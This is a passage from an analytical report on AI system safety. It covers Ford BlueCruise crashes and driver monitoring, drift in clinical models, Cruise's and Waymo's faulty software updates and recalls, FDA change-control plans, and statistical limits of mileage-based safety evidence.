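At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a 23-year-old woman was travelling north on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. BlueCruise was driving her Ford Mach-E hands-free at about 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. Both men were outside their cars or getting out, and both died. Neither the Ford's driver nor the car itself braked or steered away.

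The NTSB estimated the woman's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre when she crashed, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. She had also used cannabis, which may have worsened her impairment. The NTSB listed impairment first in its statement of probable cause, and WDBO reported in March 2026 that she was awaiting trial for homicide while driving under the influence. A driver this drunk could easily have crashed in any car, so the Philadelphia crash is much weaker evidence than the San Antonio crash that hands-free driving makes sober people stop paying attention.

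The car's design still gave her less protection than it could have. BlueCruise's camera was designed to detect distraction, not impairment. Ford has a separate feature that detects drowsiness and reduced alertness from variations in steering, but it does not work while BlueCruise is steering.

The software also recorded her as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds. A picture from the camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her facing forward and holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. In November 2024 investigators had a man hold a phone in the same position in a parked Mach-E. When he looked at it, the software classed him as looking through the windscreen. The camera points at the driver's face, so it can't see an object between the wheel and the windscreen. The test supports the NTSB's conclusion that she could have used her phone without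 an alert, although nobody could examine the phone to confirm that she did.

Speed mattered more here than in San Antonio. Even with the road's curve and crest, a driver could see the Elantra from at least 524 feet (160 metres) away if no other traffic was in the way. At 72 mph the car covered that distance in five seconds, so a driver who looked away just before the Elantra came into view could have hit it before any alert sounded. An attentive driver needed 122 metres to stop at that speed, which left just over one second to notice the danger, compared with about five seconds at 45 mph.

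A Hyundai Genesis travelling in the same lane may have hidden the Elantra for part of that time. The Genesis driver swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. The NTSB found that the Ford's driver had "adequate opportunity" to identify the hazard and start to avoid it. This finding is convincing for a driver at the speed limit but doubtful for one at 72 mph.

### How the car allowed that speed

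Ford's cars can adjust their cruising speed to the legal limit, using a map and a camera that reads road signs. Drivers can set this function to allow up to 20 mph over the limit, and BlueCruise works even when the function is off.

The NTSB infers that the function was off in Philadelphia, because it should have held the car to at most 65 mph, 20 mph over the posted limit of 45. That assumes the camera had read the signs. The car's map still gave the old limit of 55, so a car relying on the map could have gone at 75. Ford's design permitted the car's speed in either case, and the NTSB named Ford's failure to integrate speed control properly with BlueCruise as a contributing factor. The driver is still responsible for choosing that speed.

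### Why neither car braked

Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control ignores stationary vehicles. Ford designed it this way because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and sudden braking could endanger the traffic behind. The 65 mph threshold was not in the owner's manual.

Automatic emergency braking, a separate function, had no such cut-off. It was on in both cars, but it acts only when the combined radar and camera data reach the highest of six confidence levels. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered a stationary vehicle with the lowest level of confidence 0.4 seconds before impact, and the software requested a collision warning during the last 0.2 seconds. In San Antonio, the car kept no record of what its forward sensors had detected.

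Drivers can switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise, although it comes back on the next time they start the car. Nobody had done so in these crashes, but the option is still a poor design choice because it lets drivers remove a backup while using a system that makes them less attentive.

At 75 mph at night, Ford could reasonably count only on the driver to avoid a stopped car. Ford's denial of any defect is consistent with this, and the NTSB found no pre-crash mechanical defects in either car. The cruise control ignored the stopped cars as intended, and the monitoring software applied its rules correctly. The hazard came from relying on human supervision where the automation was weakest and accepting a 0.2-second glance as evidence of that supervision.

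Ford has a reasonable defence. Its manual told drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times, although instructions do little for a driver who knows them but whose attention still fades. Its camera was also better than the older method of sensing whether a hand is turning the wheel. In the Tesla that crashed at Williston in 2016, that older method detected the driver's hands for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that the partial automation was on. The IIHS and Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, both rated BlueCruise favourably, but those ratings show only that Ford compared well with other manufacturers.

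### Better monitoring

Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, sets stricter requirements for driver monitoring in its top-rated cars. These cars must warn drivers who look away for three seconds, or whose shorter glances away add up to ten seconds within half a minute. The count resets only after the driver watches the road for two continuous seconds. The monitoring must also detect a phone held near the top of the steering wheel.

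In San Antonio, the stricter reset would probably have helped most. If the car had kept warning the driver until he had watched the road for two seconds, he would have had a fair chance of seeing the Honda in time. In Philadelphia, the car might have issued an alert if it had detected the phone, but a drunk driver might have responded slowly or not at all.

Research supports judging drivers' attention from a pattern of glances, which reveals disengagement more accurately than any single glance. But none of the studies the NTSB cites shows that stricter monitoring reduces crashes under partial automation. Drivers may also learn to do just enough to avoid the consequences. In one road study of systems that required hands on the wheel, drivers triggered the first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average.

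A driver-monitoring camera can't detect whether a driver's mind is wandering. Mary Cummings told the Associated Press (via WDBO) that people who take their hands off the wheel are likely to take their minds off driving too. Research cited by the NTSB found that drivers may see a hazard and still not act, because they expect the automation to deal with it. Monitoring is worth improving, but it requires drivers to do more supervising, which people are bad at.

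Manufacturers can instead make the driver take part in the steering. Some systems share the steering with the driver and hold the lane less precisely, which discourages drivers from relying on them. Research suggests that this keeps drivers more engaged, but the benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel.

### Limits on place and speed

Ford already restricts hands-free driving to mapped motorways, which keeps it away from junctions and most pedestrians. The restriction doesn't depend on the driver's judgement, and the NTSB approves of it. But both crashes happened on approved roads. Ford's limits accounted for lane width and curvature but did not include a lower speed for work zones.

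The main argument for a lower top speed is that it shortens the distance needed to react and stop, by 26 metres when the speed is cut from 75 to 65 mph. At 65 mph, Ford's cruise control would also have been allowed to slow for stationary vehicles, although it would still have had to detect them. In Philadelphia, keeping to the work-zone limit would have made much more difference, and the emergency braking would have been more likely to work. The Mach-E had performed well in tests with stationary cars, but only at speeds up to about 50 mph.

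Nobody has measured how many crashes such limits would prevent. Some drivers would turn the system off and drive faster manually. That would not necessarily be more dangerous, since the IIHS found no lower crash rate for Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation than for similar cars with only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. The Nissans dated from 2017 to 2019 and the BMWs from 2013 to 2017, so newer hands-free systems may perform differently. Still, the finding makes it hard to justify high speeds on the grounds that the automation improves safety.

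### Automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking has the strongest record of the three remedies. Studies of real crashes show that automatic braking and collision warnings reduce the number and severity of collisions. Automatic braking also works when the driver is distracted or drunk, so it doesn't depend on the driver's ability to pay attention, which partial automation weakens.

Emergency braking does not yet work reliably in conditions like those in San Antonio, where the car was travelling fast towards a stationary vehicle at night. Making the system respond at lower confidence would cause more false alarms, though better sensors could ease that trade-off. Until emergency braking is reliable in such conditions, a speed limit is the more dependable protection on motorways, with emergency braking always on and stricter monitoring as a further safeguard.

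The NTSB's recommendations to Ford apply only to new vehicles. Cars already on the road will keep the old settings unless Ford changes them with an update.

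## Maintenance: outdated models, worn sensors and faulty updates

Engineers who maintain an AI component often have to update its software, on top of the cleaning and repair that any machine needs. Ford, for example, can change how a Mustang Mach-E behaves years after selling it by sending the car new software. The numbers inside a trained model stay fixed after training, so it doesn't wear down with use as brake pads do, but it becomes less accurate as the patients, buses or roads it deals with stop resembling those in its training data.

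A hospital or a robotaxi company can therefore end up with a dangerous system in which nothing has broken. To prevent this, someone has to update the model, clean and calibrate the sensors, change the software without adding new faults, and maintain the surroundings the system relies on, from crash barriers to hospital databases. Cummings called AI maintenance a major risk that people often overlook, according to the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025).

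### Changed inputs and changed links

A model learns a link between inputs, such as a patient's temperature, and an outcome, such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Drift can mean that the mix of inputs has changed, which statisticians call covariate shift, or that the same inputs no longer predict the same outcome, which they call concept drift.

Suppose a ward has 1,000 patients and a crude model that raises an alert for bacterial sepsis whenever a patient has a fever.

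| Situation | Patients with fever | Of these, patients with bacterial sepsis | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Sicker patients arrive (changed inputs) | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| A virus that causes fever spreads (changed link) | 200 | 30 | 15% |

The number of alerts doubles in both cases, but only the virus makes each alert less reliable. A nurse who notices twice as many alerts can't tell from the number alone which of the two has happened.

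The University of Michigan Hospital faced this problem in the spring of 2020 with a sepsis alert from Epic Systems, which makes record-keeping software for hospitals. A few weeks after the first Covid-19 patients arrived, nurses reported that they were getting too many alerts, and in April the hospital's committee for clinical AI switched the model off. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), who include the committee's chair, write in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that the pandemic had "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis".

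That describes a changed link. But the letter also cites changes in patients' demographics, which are changed inputs, as a cause, and it gives no figures for either. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared alerts before and during the pandemic. Total alerts rose by 43 per cent, according to Healthcare IT News' *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows*. The researchers could explain the higher share of patients with alerts by changed inputs alone, since hospitals had cancelled planned operations, leaving patients who were sicker on average. They added that even accurate alerts can be disruptive.

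The Michigan case is therefore good evidence that a sudden change in patients can make a model unusable, but weaker evidence that the link itself had changed. The model was already inaccurate before the pandemic, according to a study of earlier patients. Finlayson and colleagues do not report that the false alerts harmed anyone.

Drift is usually slower than this. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model for intensive care, trained on patients from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, about 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more case than it did in its early years and raise seven more false alarms. Missing one more case in 11 is a serious loss, and it occurs without any fault in the software or hardware.

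The obvious remedy is to retrain the model on recent patients, but that takes time and requires enough new cases. Another option is to withhold predictions for patients unlike those in the training data. The sepsis model in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) labels such patients "indeterminate". This should help when the inputs change. It is less suited to a change in the link between inputs and outcomes, because a feverish patient in a pandemic may look much like the feverish patients in the training data.

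There is little evidence that drift has caused accidents. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* notes that the performance of such models in live clinical use remains understudied. Harm from a drifting medical model would also be hard to detect, because the records of a patient who dies of sepsis after a missed alert look like those of any other patient who died of sepsis. A hospital would have to compare many patients to find the difference.

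### Measuring drift

A common measure of changed inputs is the population stability index, which banks have long used to check credit-scoring models. An analyst divides the inputs into groups and compares each group's share in the training data (e, for expected) with its share now (a, for actual):

PSI = sum of (a − e) × ln(a/e) over the groups

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A group adds nothing if its share has not changed, and a positive amount if its share has grown or shrunk. In this invented example, a hospital's patients have become older.

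| Age group | Share at training (e) | Share now (a) | (a − e) × ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 50% | 30% | 0.10 |
| 50 to 69 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 70 and over | 20% | 40% | 0.14 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.24 |

Analysts often treat a value below 0.1 as stable and a value above 0.25 as a large shift, so 0.24 would call for a closer look. These limits are conventions, and small samples can inflate the index. With ten groups and only 100 recent patients, the index averages about 0.09 even if the population has not changed.

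The index can't show whether the model now makes more errors, because the formula does not use the outcomes. Suppose the model is wrong about 2 per cent of the youngest patients, 5 per cent of the middle group and 20 per cent of the oldest. Its overall error rate rises from 6.5 to 10.1 per cent as the share of older patients grows. The rate would stay the same if the model were equally accurate for all ages, and fall if it were worst with the young, but the index would be 0.24 in all three cases.

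The index can miss a changed link altogether. In the ward with fevers, it is about 0.08 whether the alerts stay as reliable as before or become half as reliable. An analyst who used the conventional limits would ignore that value in either case.

To measure a model's errors, somebody has to compare its predictions with what happened. Driving software can sometimes do this quickly. If it predicts where a bus will be in two seconds, it can check the bus's position two seconds later. The comparison is harder in hospitals. A doctor who responds to a correct sepsis alert may prevent the sepsis, which makes the alert look false. What hospitals record as sepsis can also change. According to Finlayson and colleagues, hospitals documented more cases after payment rules changed, and competing definitions vary between hospitals and over time.

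For this reason they recommend combining statistical monitoring with reports from clinicians, who should tell the hospital when a model's predictions no longer fit their own judgement. At Michigan, nurses reported the problem. However, staff are less likely to notice that an alert has stopped going off than that it goes off too often.

### Sensors that point the wrong way

Even an up-to-date model gives bad answers if its sensors no longer point where the software assumes. Calibration measures a sensor's position and response and corrects for any error. A technician may need to recalibrate a car's sensors after replacing the windscreen in front of a camera or repairing the bumper that covers a radar.

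Small alignment errors matter at long range. A radar that points 1 degree to one side misplaces a car 100 metres ahead by about 1.75 metres, nearly half the width of a motorway lane. The software may then place a stationary car from its own lane in the next one and fail to brake for it, or brake for a car that is in the next lane.

Software can check for this error on the road. When a car drives straight ahead, fixed objects such as signs should appear to move straight backwards. At 30 metres per second, a radar misaligned by 1 degree would show them sliding sideways at about half a metre per second, and the software can correct the angle or warn the owner. Dirt is a different problem because it can weaken the signal without shifting it. Somebody has to notice that a lens needs wiping, and a robotaxi has no driver to do so.

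Crash investigations provide little evidence about the calibration of cars with AI components. In the Tempe crash, for example, investigators found no sensor faults. The clearest case is an aviation accident that involved fixed-rule automation.

In the Lion Air 737 MAX crash of October 2018, the vane that gave MCAS its false reading was a used replacement. Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated it, so it read about 21 degrees too high. Lion Air's technicians fitted it the day before the crash, and the investigators could not establish that they had tested it properly. The pilots of the next flight struggled with the fault but landed safely. The plane crashed on the flight after that, killing all 189 people on board.

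A proper check by either the repair shop or the airline would probably have prevented the crash. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare the readings from the two vanes, which would probably have prevented it too.

### The Cruise robotaxi and the articulated bus

Cummings bases her case for maintaining AI partly on a Cruise robotaxi's collision with an articulated bus in San Francisco on 23 March 2023. Claims Journal (2023) reported that the car had moderate damage and nobody was hurt. In IEEE Spectrum, Cummings connects the crash with drift, arguing that a company's model for detecting buses will probably drift if its cars learn to drive in a city with one kind of bus and then move to a city with other kinds.

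Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a different fault, in how a robotaxi's software predicted the movement of an articulated bus. The bus was pulling out of a stop ahead of the robotaxi, and the software detected both its front and rear sections. As the bus moved into the robotaxi's lane, the rear section hid the front one. When the bus slowed down, the software predicted that the hidden front section was still moving forward and would pull the rear section with it, so the robotaxi began to brake too late.

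A design fault in predicting how articulated vehicles move explains the crash better than drift does. The software had detected both halves of the bus, so it had not mistaken the bus for another kind of vehicle, and nothing in Cruise's report suggests that the city's buses had changed. No test caught the fault before Cruise introduced it in a software update on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash, and it remained in the versions released in February.

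Cummings's account may still be partly right. Cruise's recall report does not mention the assumption about the bus's length or the rejected lidar data that she describes. But the software predicted that the rear of the bus would keep moving, so it may well have given too little weight to measurements showing that it was slowing down. Insufficient training on articulated buses, which she blamed at the National Academies workshop, could also explain the poor prediction. But that would be a gap in the original design, unless Cruise's model had once handled such buses well.

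NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) lists the cause as "NR", meaning not reported. Cruise installed a fix in all its cars two days after the crash and recalled the software in 300 of them.

The best-known road crash attributed to an outdated model is better evidence for the risks of updating a model than for the risks of leaving it outdated. Cummings is right that driving models need frequent updates to cope with new vehicles, roadworks and traffic patterns, but each update can also break something that worked.

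### Waymo's update and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had a similar problem with an update in 2025. Drivers in Texas, as elsewhere in the United States, must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from its side. Waymo's robotaxis stopped for such buses but sometimes drove on before children had finished getting on or off.

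Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature to stop robotaxis from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 the company released a version with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. This version could wrongly classify a robotaxi waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and direct the robotaxi past the bus to clear the road.

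The feature for giving way had caused no such behaviour before, and Waymo had no reason to expect that a better prediction method would make its cars pass school buses. The hazard came from combining the two, as in the accidents Leveson describes in which every part works. Engineers who tested only the predictions, or only the response to a stationary bus, could easily have missed it.

Companies often release software to a small part of the fleet first, to limit the damage from faults like this. This works well for common faults but not for rare ones. Suppose a fleet meets 5,000 stopped school buses a week and a new fault causes a violation in one in 2,000 encounters. If 5 per cent of the cars have the new software, they meet 250 buses a week, and the first violation takes eight weeks on average. Waymo's release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, about four weeks after it came out.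 The first event that Waymo later attributed to the fault was on 22 September, when a robotaxi slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued.

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, while investigating a rise in such events. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open its own investigation on 17 October, covering an estimated 2,000 vehicles (NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025)). On 30 October a safety committee at Waymo decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. The correction reached all the cars between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. By then, police had issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault.

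The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted more violations. It reported 19 to Waymo and asked the company to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. In one, a robotaxi stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Five of the 19 came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to reassure the district about its software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Those five do not prove that the correction failed, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November.

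A week after the rollout ended, NHTSA was still asking Waymo by email whether it had a software fix and whether it had suspended driving during the times the district requested (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district told CBS News that Waymo refused to stop. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall of the software in 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the correction. Recalls are usually used to get owners to have a product repaired, but Waymo owned every car, so this one mainly put the fault and the remedy on the public record.

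### Violations after the correction

At least four of Austin's violations came after the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Austin had documented 23 violations by late January 2026, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

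Not all of the later violations had the cause that Waymo had corrected. The NTSB opened an investigation in January, and its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of them. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on the opposite side of the road. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, an employee who can advise the car from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

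The software had stopped correctly and had not wrongly classified itself as an obstruction. The November correction could not have prevented this violation, because a person in another state made the mistake that set the car moving again. Waymo's design is also partly to blame, since it let a single wrong answer restart a car that had stopped safely. These facts are preliminary, and the NTSB has not determined a probable cause. It expected the investigation to take 12 to 14 months.

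*Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo also met the district in December 2025 to discuss the collection of data on the buses' "various light patterns and conditions". If the cars have trouble recognising some patterns, the remedy would be better training data rather than a change to when the cars give way.

Waymo says that none of the Austin violations led to a collision and that its cars behave better around school buses than people do. It noted that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus. But people drive past school buses far more often than Waymo's cars do, so a fair comparison needs violations per encounter. Waymo's safety board reviewed rates for human drivers before deciding on the recall, but the recall report does not include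 them.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but those months include the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and violations don't lead to citations unless a camera or police officer records them.

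The query was still open in late November 2026, so it's too early to say that the correction failed. Waymo may have fixed the fault it described while other faults, including human ones, caused the same dangerous behaviour. To decide what to fix, the engineers need to know whether the correction failed or other faults were responsible. A company that counts a repair as finished once every car has the new software hasn't checked whether the repair worked.

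### Roads, power and data

A system also depends on things its maker does not own. A clear example is the fatal crash in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018. A Tesla Model X using Autopilot, the company's partial automation system, steered out of its motorway lane into the triangular area before an exit ramp. It sped up to about 71 mph and hit the end of a concrete barrier. The driver, probably distracted by a game on his phone, did not respond and was killed.

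The end of the barrier had a crash cushion, which crumples to absorb the energy of a collision. Another car had crushed it 11 days earlier, and it had not been repaired. The NTSB found that the California Highway Patrol had failed to report the damage and that the state transport department was systematically slow to repair such equipment. The board concluded that the Tesla's driver would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working.

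The NTSB attributed the crash to the limitations of Autopilot and the driver's inattention, with Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers as a contributing factor. It cited the unrepaired cushion only as a contributor to the severity of the driver's injuries. The cushion was ordinary road equipment that would have protected the driver of any car, so the case is more relevant to road maintenance than to AI. Still, it is the strongest evidence from a road accident that better maintenance would have saved a life.

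Other problems in an AI component's surroundings affect it directly. Lung and Carlson describe how a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 put out traffic lights, and Waymo's robotaxis froze and blocked other cars. Similarly, the map in the Ford that crashed in Philadelphia had an outdated speed limit.

In hospitals, the surroundings are mostly data. Finlayson and colleagues list many ways in which a change elsewhere can upset a model:

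- A hospital buys different scanners, and a model for detecting hip fractures turns out to depend on the old ones.
- Staff start using a new set of diagnostic codes, whose definitions differ from those the model learned.
- A routine update to the records software changes the meaning of a variable, and the model goes on using it as before.

The people who make these changes may not know that a model depends on their work. Finlayson and colleagues therefore want hospitals to flag every change in equipment or software that affects a model's input data, and to check the model's results afterwards. They also suggest running a model silently when it is introduced in a new setting, so that staff can compare its predictions with real outcomes before any clinician acts on them.

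Road maintenance can itself create conditions that a robotaxi can't handle. Road authorities can't notify every carmaker in the same way whenever they put out cones, so the car has to cope with roads as it finds them. On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed a recall because its cars might enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving in them (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026)). California had already barred the cars from its freeways after several entered construction zones, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide while it worked on a remedy.

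### How regulators deal with changing models

Regulators traditionally approve a fixed version of a product, which works badly for a model that needs regular retraining. If every change requires a new review, manufacturers may leave an outdated model in use to avoid the delay and expense. But an update released without outside review can introduce a serious fault.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, offers a compromise called a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a significant change to a device. Under a law passed in 2022, it can instead submit a plan for future changes along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new review each time.

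In its guidance of December 2024, the FDA asks for a plan that describes the changes, includes a protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data for retraining, the tests the new version must pass, and the procedure for releasing and monitoring it. The maker of a sepsis model, for example, might plan to retrain it every year on recent patients. The maker could commit to releasing a new version only if it detects at least 85 per cent of cases in a separate group of 2,000 patients, with no more false alarms than before. The changes must stay within the device's intended use, so the plan could not turn a device for adults into one for children.

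The arrangement makes a manufacturer decide what counts as success before it has a new version that it wants to sell. But a plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw, and its tests can miss hazards like any others. More importantly, the plan allows a manufacturer to update a model but doesn't require it to, so a hospital could still be using a model that has drifted even with an authorised plan on file.

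American carmakers need no such plan. Waymo could release its August 2025 software without asking NHTSA, which became involved only after cars had passed school buses. Countries that apply the United Nations' Regulation 156, including those of the European Union, require manufacturers to have an approved system for managing software updates and to tell the authorities when an update affects something the authorities have approved.

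A plan like the FDA's might have helped Waymo, but only if the plan's tests covered the whole car. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider how planned changes affect one another and the rest of the device. If Waymo's engineers had been asked to do the same for a new way of predicting other drivers' intentions, they would have had to look for every feature that used those predictions, including the one that moved a car out of a bus's way.

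A full review of every update would also delay corrections. Waymo finished rolling out its correction for the school-bus fault 18 days after deciding to make it, and a regulator's review could have added months. Going back to the version from before August might have been faster than writing new software, although it would also have undone any other improvements in the update. Regulators could reasonably let companies restore an earlier version immediately and reserve the slower checks for new behaviour.

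## Testing: what it can miss and how it can itself cause accidents

Testing can contribute to accidents by passing an unsafe system. Cruise and Waymo both tested their updates before release but missed faults that later caused a Cruise robotaxi to hit a bus and a Waymo robotaxi to pass a stopped school bus. Testing can also cause harm directly when the system being tested hurts someone, as happened in Tempe.

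More testing can catch faults that earlier tests missed, but no company can test enough before release to show that its system is safe from failures as rare as fatal crashes.

### How many miles are enough

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how many miles automated cars would have to drive without a death to show that their death rate was no higher than the American rate in 2013. That rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

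If the true rate is F deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−Fn) when F is small. For 95 per cent confidence, we look for the rate at which such a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time. Setting e^(−Fn) to 0.05 gives Fn ≈ 3, so the upper limit on the rate is

F ≈ 3/n

For a limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

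This is the best case because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. One death raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the distance to 435 million miles, and two deaths raise the distance to about 578 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent requires observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years to drive.

Injuries are much easier to measure than deaths. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury is enough to suggest that an automated car does no worse. If injuries are rare, a company can infer that deaths are rare too, but the inference is uncertain because a car that avoids minor bumps might still fail in a few situations that are nearly always fatal.

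A bigger fleet could drive the required distance sooner. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that 10,000 cars could do it in six weeks. But a company with 10,000 cars on public roads has in effect already released its product, so the public is exposed to the risk before the cars have been proven safe.

### Miles driven with earlier software

The formula assumes that F stays the same for all n miles, but a software update can change it. Waymo's cars were not known to pass stopped school buses before an update in August 2025 introduced the fault, so no amount of driving before then could have revealed it.

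Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026. If a company with a fleet that size released new software every two months, each version would cover about 33 million miles. Even if no one died in those miles, the company could only conclude that the death rate was below 9 per 100 million miles, which is roughly eight times the rate for human drivers.

Miles driven before a software change can still be evidence of safety after it. If engineers change only how the car chooses where to pick up passengers, its record of braking for pedestrians is still good evidence, provided they can show that the two functions don't affect each other. To show this, they need to know how the software works, and driving more miles doesn't provide that knowledge. Showing it is hardest when they have retrained a model, because retraining can change the model's response to any input.

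### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. On its safety page, Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, adjusting for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
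| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The comparison counts every crash, regardless of fault. Human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, and Waymo had three. The biggest improvement was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404. The improvement was smaller for rear-end injury crashes, where Waymo had 88 and human drivers would have had 169. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. They include both cars that ran into a Waymo and cars that a Waymo ran into, so the total doesn't measure how often people hit robotaxis from behind.

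Waymo produced these figures itself, but the IIHS, the insurers' research body, had already reached a similar conclusion from earlier data. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA in those years, while people report only about half of their crashes to the police, so the researchers read the companies' reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. They found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

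This method depends on the researchers' judgement, but even a large error would not reverse the result. They counted 64 Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). If they had wrongly left out another 64, Waymo's rate would still be 37 per cent lower. The results for individual cities are less stable. The IIHS found 35 per cent fewer crashes in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

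Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the newest cars with driver assistance, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports. This suggests that Waymo's advantage does not come mainly from automatic emergency braking, although some critics argue that it does because the average human-driven car is old and lacks modern safety equipment (Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026)). Waymo did its insurance research with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so it is less independent than the IIHS study, although Quartz (2026) notes that it was peer reviewed.

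Together, these findings are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. The evidence doesn't cover freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out, or cities with different weather. It also doesn't cover other robotaxi companies, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The IIHS counted 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox but could not calculate crash rates for either company. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all the companies that report to NHTSA, but this method can't show whether any of them crashes more or less often than people do.

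The evidence on deaths is also weaker than it looks. Waymo's total of 271 million miles is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure applies only to a record without deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a stopped Waymo and died after being hit by a second car. Both deaths count in this comparison even though the Waymos were standing still, because the national death rate also includes crashes involving blameless drivers. With at least two deaths, the upper limit on Waymo's death rate is at least 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, so it is a poor benchmark for cars that stay on city streets.

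A good average can also hide a specific hazard. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes this problem and lists robotaxi incidents, many of which involved no crash. For example, the San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents with robotaxis, and those that only delayed its crews would not appear in a table of injuries. Neither would Waymo's school-bus violations. A low injury rate is a good reason to let a company keep operating, but the company should still fix the hazards it can.

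### Test cases that differ from real use

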